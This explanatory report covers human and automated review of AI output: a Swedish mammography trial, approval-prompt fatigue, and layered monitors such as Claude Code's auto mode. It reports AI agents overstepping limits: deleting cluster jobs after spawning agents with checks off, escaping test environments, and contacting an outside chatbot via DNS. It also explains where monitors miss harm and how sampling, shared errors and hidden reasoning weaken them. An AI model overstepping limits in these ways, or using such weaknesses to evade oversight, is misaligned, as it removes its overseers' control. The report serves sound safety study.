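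Radiologists have also questioned how far the Swedish results apply elsewhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast-imaging unit in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that MASAI tested one AI system and one type of machine, in one country, with fairly experienced readers. It also did not measure long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. PRAIM partly addresses these limits because it covered a wider range of sites and machines and used a different AI system. A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites, described in Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), should address more of them. It tests a bigger change, replacing the second reader with software.

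Readers may also rely too heavily on the score. Lång and colleagues point out that false positives did not increase, so readers were not just recalling everyone the software flagged. In the full trial, readers recalled only 39 percent of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But trusting low scores too much would cause missed cancers, so the later result on interval cancers is more reassuring. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on the AI could grow once people hear that it is safe.

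### What made it work, and what offices lack

The score had to separate risky scans from safe ones, and it did. Radiologists found cancer in 0.2 of every 1,000 women with scores of 1 to 7 and in 72 of every 1,000 with a score of 10. Transpara's developers built and tested the score on more than 10,000 cancers labelled from biopsy results. Few offices have similar data, so many would have to use the AI's own stated confidence, which was hardly better than guessing in Ahuja's tests on real fund filings.

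Even a good score needs checking where it will be used. Transpara's makers set it to put about a tenth of scans in each score group, but only 7.2 percent of the Swedish scans scored 10. Updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version of an AI model gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. An office whose supplier updates its language model every few months would have to keep testing whether its cut-off still works.

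Such testing depends on finding out which items were actually bad. Sweden has a cancer registry, and women with missed cancers eventually see a doctor, so the trial could count the cancers it missed. Even so, the final results came out three years after the last woman joined. But a security hole in software can stay hidden for years, and a wrongly denied claim may never be recorded as an error if the claimant doesn't appeal.

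Testing a risk score also requires enough errors. At its illustrative error rates, the invented firm produces 20 wrong refund replies a day, so it could collect 244 errors, the number of cancers in MASAI's safety analysis, in about 12 days. Claim denials produce only 1.2 errors a day, so collecting as many would take more than 200 working days even if every error were found. The firm could therefore reasonably try a risk score on refund replies first.

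MASAI also relied on skilled readers. Of its 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. The radiologists regularly overruled the software. An office worker who reviews AI output may have had no training in finding the AI's mistakes. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

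Finally, Swedish screening already had two readers for every scan, so the trial could remove one and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram. It could also compare its results with an established standard. Most office work gets one reviewer or none, so using a score to assign review there could remove the only reviewer. MASAI did not test this, and PRAIM only estimated its effect. An office could get closer to the Swedish arrangement by briefly reviewing every item and using the score to decide which ones get a longer review or a second reviewer.

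## What human approval catches, and how it fails under load

The Swedish radiologists were specialists who only read mammograms during a session. The person approving an AI agent's actions is usually its user, who is in the middle of something else.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind of approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in which an AI agent asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured.

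Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides in the user's place. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. About one in ten of the dangerous commands, 110 in total, would have passed both checks.

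Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approvals like these can badly distort a checking budget. In the invented firm, a 53-minute review cuts the average loss on a code change from $1,000 to $30. A reviewer who caught errors at the testers' rate would leave $864, but the firm's records would show an approval in both cases. (The firm's figures are illustrative.)

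Anthropic's data on ordinary use show a similar pattern. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of prompts about single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes for a whole task. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

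A 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of commands if 97 of every 100 were harmless. Users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they read plans more carefully. The experiment is better evidence because every tester saw a command that should have been refused.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

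Anthropic sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have clicked faster than they would at work. The real sessions are closer to normal conditions, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who chose auto mode may have given their agents safer work, and the flagging system may have picked up different kinds of session in the two modes. The 89 percent figure covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, so a firm would also need to know how often the auto mode classifier blocks harmless commands.

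People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse every action of a simulated assistant during a day of errands and travel. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked these seven 59.6 percent of the time. One of them, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was so mild that 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. Participants blocked the other six 68 percent of the time.

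### Why people approve what they should refuse

Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The difference in frequency probably matters, because people miss rare things more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 percent.

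Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

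People who search for rare targets can usually still tell good items from bad. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 publications, reports that studies consistently find these searchers demand more evidence before calling an item bad. They therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. Some of this adjustment is sensible, since the formula for the best review time also gives shorter reviews when errors are rarer. But the formula also accounts for the stakes, whereas someone who has approved hundreds of harmless prompts may treat the next one the same way even if it would delete a database.

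Reviewers may also get worse because they tire, but this is less certain. Psychologists have found a decline in attention over time, the "vigilance decrement", in many repetitive visual tasks. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, noted that little was known about it in radiologists. A later study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no significant decline among experts who read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row. They became faster and called back fewer healthy women. The only other study found a small drop in the share of cancers that readers detected.

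The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers may therefore reflect expectation more than tiredness. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. An organization should try to find out which explanation applies to its own reviewers, because a break helps with tiredness but may not change what a reviewer expects.

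People also defer to machines. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Even when asked directly, only 37.5 percent of the physicians said the system had got worse. Some physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy for deference. In the last stage, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study was a laboratory test of one skill, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

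Even a careful reader can miss a harmful action when the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

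### When escalating less is safer

Turan's simulation, in which escalating everything let more dangerous actions through, covers 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules and an AI model score each action for risk, and the system escalates every action above a chosen score and lets the rest go ahead. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, *C*. From then on, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. For review number *n*, once *n* is above *C*, the chance is

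max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 20 percent by the 65th review. If the system escalates everything, the reviewer does about the last 60 reviews at that level, and 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through. At the best setting, the system escalates 64 percent of the actions, and 42 percent of the dangerous ones get through. The system lets some dangerous actions pass without review, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to make up for it. With a capacity of 10, the same setting is still best, with 56 percent of the dangerous actions getting through, compared with 69 percent at full escalation.

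Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it in people. The finding that safety peaks below full escalation follows directly from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. If reviewers held up as well as the mammogram readers did, escalating everything would be the safest choice, and its only drawback would be the expense. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If a team's reviewers catch so little while fresh, reducing their workload won't solve the problem.

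The simulation depends on which actions count as dangerous, and Turan decided that alone. To see how much opinions might vary, Turan then had an AI model label the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that. If they disagree as much, an organization has to tell its reviewers what to refuse before it can measure which dangerous actions they miss.

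### Better prompts or less reliance on them

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that putting a person "in the loop" is a shallow form of oversight. People can step in usefully only if they understand the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it. Passi and Singh say that companies tend to provide an approval button but neglect these other conditions, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. Users may then take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

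In one of Passi and Singh's examples, an agent in a biology laboratory had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the data for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. The answer happened to fall within the accepted range, so a reviewer who checked only the result would have approved it. The researchers found the error by going through the agent's steps, which can take a long time. In another example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. Reading the 7,230-word log would take half an hour at 240 words a minute.

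Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who hand work to AI get less practice at it and lose the skills they would need to spot the AI's mistakes. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine's user judges a finished page, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out.

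The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence that people miss errors. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays, and not about people who review the AI's output. A claims officer who still decides some cases by hand might lose very little skill. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent of each other.

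Other researchers are trying to improve the prompts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice lines into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

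| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

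The last screen cut harmful approvals by more than half compared with the first. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the difference between the last two screens could be chance. On both of those screens, people approved 7 of the 30 harmful requests where the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. The study was exploratory, with only 20 people per screen. Half the requests were harmful, so it also can't show how well the screens would work on the fiftieth prompt of a day when nothing has gone wrong.

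Another redesign did worse than ordinary prompts. A second group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When asked to approve an overreaching action, they did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group without rules. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. For a third group, an AI model screened the actions first and escalated all seven bad ones, but participants still approved 46 percent of those.

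The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the two critical papers suggest. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend checkpoints before consequential actions and screens that let people review related actions together. They doubt that a better screen is enough when the reviewer is tired, untrained or under pressure to approve. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support both sides, because the best screen helped a great deal but still let through nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

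Anthropic's solution is to stop asking people for most approvals. Willison (2026), who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant confirmation prompts don't keep users safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is consistent with its experiment if users, unlike the testers, have few reviews to do and take their time over them.

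### What to ask people to approve, and how often

The most promising change is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. Suppose a coding agent sends a user 60 approval requests in an afternoon, and one is dangerous. At 16 seconds each, reviewing them takes 16 minutes. If an automated rule clears 48 easily reversible actions and the agent groups the other 12 into four decisions, the user can spend four minutes on each decision in the same total time. One decision in four then contains something to refuse, instead of one in 60. Research on rare targets suggests that this would make the user readier to refuse, although those experiments mostly involved searching images. The change works only if the rule doesn't clear the dangerous action and each group is small enough to read.

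The riskiest steps, such as irreversible actions, need separate approval even after a person has approved the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, though agents often change their plans as they work. People may also welcome some interruptions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

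Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle permission requests. They recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can undo an action, and that users be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, since a user who has clicked yes 20 times may just be tired of the question.

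Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how many they approve per hour, how often they overrule the AI and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. No single limit will suit every job. Anthropic's testers were doing much worse after 50 prompts, while the mammogram readers showed no significant decline over as many as 200 cases.

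A firm can start from the time each review should take. With ten reviewers, the invented firm's best plan allows 53 minutes for a code change, 20 for a claim denial and 1.7 for a refund reply. In an eight-hour day, one person could review nine code changes, 24 denials or about 280 refund replies. Reading 280 similar replies is probably too much for most people. If each of the ten reviewers instead took six code changes, four denials and 50 replies, they would do the same work in the same hours. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of rotation, along with enforced breaks. It requires reviewers who can judge both code and claims, and a firm without them would have to rotate people within narrower groups. If reviewers still catch fewer errors late in the day, the firm should lower the daily limit.

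Reviewers need enough time to read what they approve. Hossain and colleagues' best screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the simplest one. That adds less than four minutes to 12 decisions but almost an hour and a half to 300, so a firm may have to reduce the number of prompts before its reviewers have time to use better ones.

Slowing people down does not help by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Forcing them to respond more slowly didn't work, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was mixing in short periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. A firm that adds a waiting period or a second signature should check whether its reviewers catch more. The extra time is more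 likely to help if reviewers can compare the request with something, such as the user's original instructions or the source documents.

Managers can also cancel out the benefit by rewarding speed. Mitchell and colleagues advise employers to drop targets that reward volume and not to let people approve output they benefit from. If the invented firm expected each code reviewer to finish 20 changes a day, the reviewer would have 24 minutes for each instead of 53, and the average loss remaining in each change would rise from $30 to about $200.

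## Spending computing power on automated monitors

If a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, reviewing one day's actions for two minutes each would take a person about 33,000 hours. An automated monitor can read them all, but reasoning carefully about every action takes a lot of computing power. Companies therefore check actions in layers. An automatic check that uses little computing power looks at every action, a model that uses more examines what the first check flags, and a person sees only what that model passes on.

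### What each layer costs

Let c₁ be the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second and c₃ the cost of a person's review. If the first check flags a share *f* of all actions, and the second passes on a share *h* of those, the average cost of monitoring one action is

c₁ + f·c₂ + f·h·c₃

Suppose 100 of the million actions are harmful. The first check has a miss rate of 17 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the rates Anthropic first published for auto mode, its monitor for coding agents. It flags 83 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. About 49 of every 50 alerts are false despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Reviewing all the alerts at two minutes each takes 136 hours a day, the work of 17 people.

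A second check that keeps 90 percent of the harmful actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones leaves about 275 alerts, or nine hours of review. But it discards eight harmful actions that the first check had caught, so the total number caught falls from 83 to 75.

For illustration, suppose the first check costs 0.1 cents, the second 2 cents and a person's review $2. With both checks, monitoring costs about $1,630 a day, or 0.16 cents per action. Without the second check, it costs about $9,170 a day. The table adds the losses from harmful actions that go undetected, assuming people recognize every harmful action they see.

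| Stakes per harmful action | Daily total with no monitoring | First check, then people | Both checks, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $9,300 | $1,900 |
| $200 | $20,000 | $12,600 | $6,700 |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $94,200 | $128,100 |

If a harmful action costs the company less than about $22, monitoring isn't worth its cost. Between $22 and about $910, the company should use both checks. Above $910, catching eight more harmful actions is worth 127 more hours of review, so the company should skip the second check and have people review everything the first one flags. A company can also use the second check for some tasks, such as changes to internal documents, and skip it for others, such as payments. If reviewers are so busy that a minute of their time is worth $1.98, as at the invented firm, the $910 threshold rises to about $1,800.

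The assumption about how well reviewers recognize harmful actions matters more than the prices. One in 49 actions on the long list is harmful, compared with more than one in four on the short list, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. If the share of harmful actions that reviewers recognize on the long list is less than 90 percent of the share they recognize on the short list, the second check saves money and catches more harmful actions, whatever the stakes.

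More than half of the $1,630 pays for the first check, because it runs on every action. If a simple rule could clear 90 percent of actions at no cost, the company would save $900 a day but miss any harmful action the rule cleared. Spending more on the first check can also make sense. A version that cost ten times as much and missed 7 percent instead of 17 would add $9,000 a day and catch nine more harmful actions, at $1,000 each.

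### How auto mode divides the work

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to letting the agent run with no permission checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, rules first approve the safest actions without sending them to a classifier. The agent may read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the user's project, where version control lets the user review and undo the edits. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would then never reach the classifier.

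Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

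| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Missed overeager actions | Missed data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the million-action example, the first stage alone would flag about 85,000 harmless actions a day. The second stage still flags roughly 89 percent of the overeager actions it receives and 5 percent of the harmless ones, nearly the same rates as the second check in the example. Adding another such model after auto mode might not bring the same improvement again. The remaining false alarms looked harmful even after careful reasoning, so a similar model would probably flag them too.

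The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

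The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This keeps the agent's justifications from influencing the verdict and keeps out most prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages too gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

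When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

False alarms cost less when the monitor blocks the action and the agent tries another way than when a person reviews each one. If a retry costs 5 cents in computing, 4,000 false alarms a day cost $200, compared with $8,000 for human review. Blocking therefore suits tasks that usually have a safer route. It works less well for a payment to a supplier, which has no safer substitute, so a person will still need to deal with payments that are wrongly blocked.

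### What changed after March

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Before the August change, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version caught.

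The figures of 17, 11 and 7 percent don't show steady progress, because each covers a different kind of action. The 17 percent is for overeager actions, the 11 percent for the obviously dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and the 7 percent for deliberate attacks. Overeager actions are probably the hardest to spot because they resemble what the user asked for, and they are also the kind an ordinary company will meet most often.

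OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested both products by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review, so the monitor stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks on Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without auto mode and never with it, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The test is better evidence about OpenAI's monitor than about Anthropic's, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

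### Keeping the computing cost down

Anthropic says auto mode adds "a small number of extra tokens" per action (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and it no longer charges most individual and team users for these tokens. A monitor's overhead depends largely on how often it has to reread the same text.

For illustration, an agent session of 40 actions that each add 500 tokens ends up 20,000 tokens long. A separate monitor that rereads the whole session at every action will have processed 410,000 tokens, over 20 times as many. If the monitor caches its intermediate results, it processes only the new text each time, with a small charge for using the stored results. Auto mode's second stage saves money this way because it reads almost exactly what the first stage has just read.

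The model doing the work can check itself with even less computing power, because it has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for people misusing Claude. After each reply, Claude gets a short instruction to report whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind, and how urgently a person should look at it. The answer takes a few tokens. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

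At that false-alarm rate, a company with millions of conversations gets too many alerts for people to read. It needs the urgency score to send people the most urgent ones, and it can pass the rest to another model. The 78 percent measures agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both models overlook doesn't count as a miss.

### How AI companies monitor their own agents

AI companies use agents to write code and run experiments on their own systems, often with more access than any customer would allow. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main oversight of these agents, and that companies often build them from their own models. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Risk Report* (2026), covering February to July, describes monitors that read records of internal AI use after the fact. A blog post about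 the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), states how much they read.

| Internal AI use | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Output and the request behind it | 25% |
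| Other use with signs of tool use | Output and the request behind it | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Output and the request behind it | 0.02%, not consistently |

A further automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read.

These rates broadly rise with the stakes, since a high-impact action is over 1,000 times as likely to get the fuller check as something in the last row. But with sampling, the monitor also misses every harmful action it doesn't read. If it catches 83 percent of the harmful actions it reads and reads a quarter of them, it catches about 21 percent overall. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, it catches one in 600. Even an agent that takes 100 separate harmful steps would go undetected about 85 percent of the time at that rate.

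An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored once gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

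A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Outside suppliers had hired about 50,000 people to give feedback on Claude, and for 11 months a setting disabled the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology requests from them. The setting also disabled the log of flags, so there was no sudden drop in flags to investigate. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. A company can guard against this with very few resources by regularly sending each monitor a harmless test item that should trigger an alert.

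### Searching 481 million transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to search its records for past harm. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills because the test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

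Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of transcripts for such incidents. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a fourth because it left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

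Here *f* was 1.9 percent. If a review by Claude cost 5 cents (an invented price), the second stage would have cost $460,000, and reviewing everything would have cost $24 million. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but doesn't show that it missed few others, because the first stage looked for the kind of sign those incidents had left. It would not have found an agent that did serious damage without using the internet.

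Anthropic has since added a classifier that runs during its internal tests. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

### Delays and wrong dismissals by people

An AI agent can keep running long after a monitor flags it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. Almost 90 percent of the delay came after the person had started to look. If an agent can do serious damage in that time, a faster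 monitor won't help much. The company should instead let the monitor pause the run while the person investigates, since a pause does little harm if the alert turns out to be false.

People can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic uses monitors to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, because a model that can cheat in them may learn to cheat elsewhere. By the spring of 2026, the monitors were flagging environments faster than people could review them. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in use. In the million-action example, reviewers who wrongly dismissed one in five of the 75 harmful actions would reduce the total catch to 60, a larger loss than at the second layer.

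### METR's review

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an outside evaluation group, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from internal agents at four companies. In the same period, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models aren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"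 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors again. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Their judgment should worry anyone who hopes to rely on monitoring, because the main reason for the low risk will disappear as models become more capable. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as whether monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent running without permission. Apollo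 Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

A second monitor is worth much less if it tends to miss the same harmful actions as the first. In the million-action example, the first monitor misses 17 harmful actions. Suppose the company runs another monitor alongside it, with the same error rates and price, and a person reviews anything either one flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, the new monitor catches 14 of the 17. It also adds about 4,000 false alarms, so each extra catch costs about $640. If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes and the new one catches only a fifth of the 17, each extra catch costs about $2,650.

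A monitor can easily make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Auto mode's classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models users could choose for the agent. When the agent treats a vague request as permission to delete something, a classifier built on the same model may well read the request the same way. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved this kind of misreading. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, but both still have to interpret the user's words.

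People share some of these errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused six of them. At their average rate they would have refused about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people as well.

Self-assessment is the extreme case, because the model is checking its own conversations. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that someone who has talked a model into helping with a crime may also have talked it out of seeing anything wrong. A separate, smaller classifier understands less, but the attacker has not been persuading it. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has nonetheless revealed large-scale misuse that their other methods had not identified. A model that understands a long conversation will notice things a simple filter can't, but it can still miss cases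 where someone has fooled it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and fixed limits that the model cannot argue its way around. A company can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by planting harmful actions and counting how many the second monitor catches among those the first one missed. The second monitor's overall miss rate doesn't measure this, because it also covers actions the first monitor caught.

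Most monitors also depend on what a model writes, including its written reasoning, and that evidence may be getting worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Running more monitors over the same text won't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

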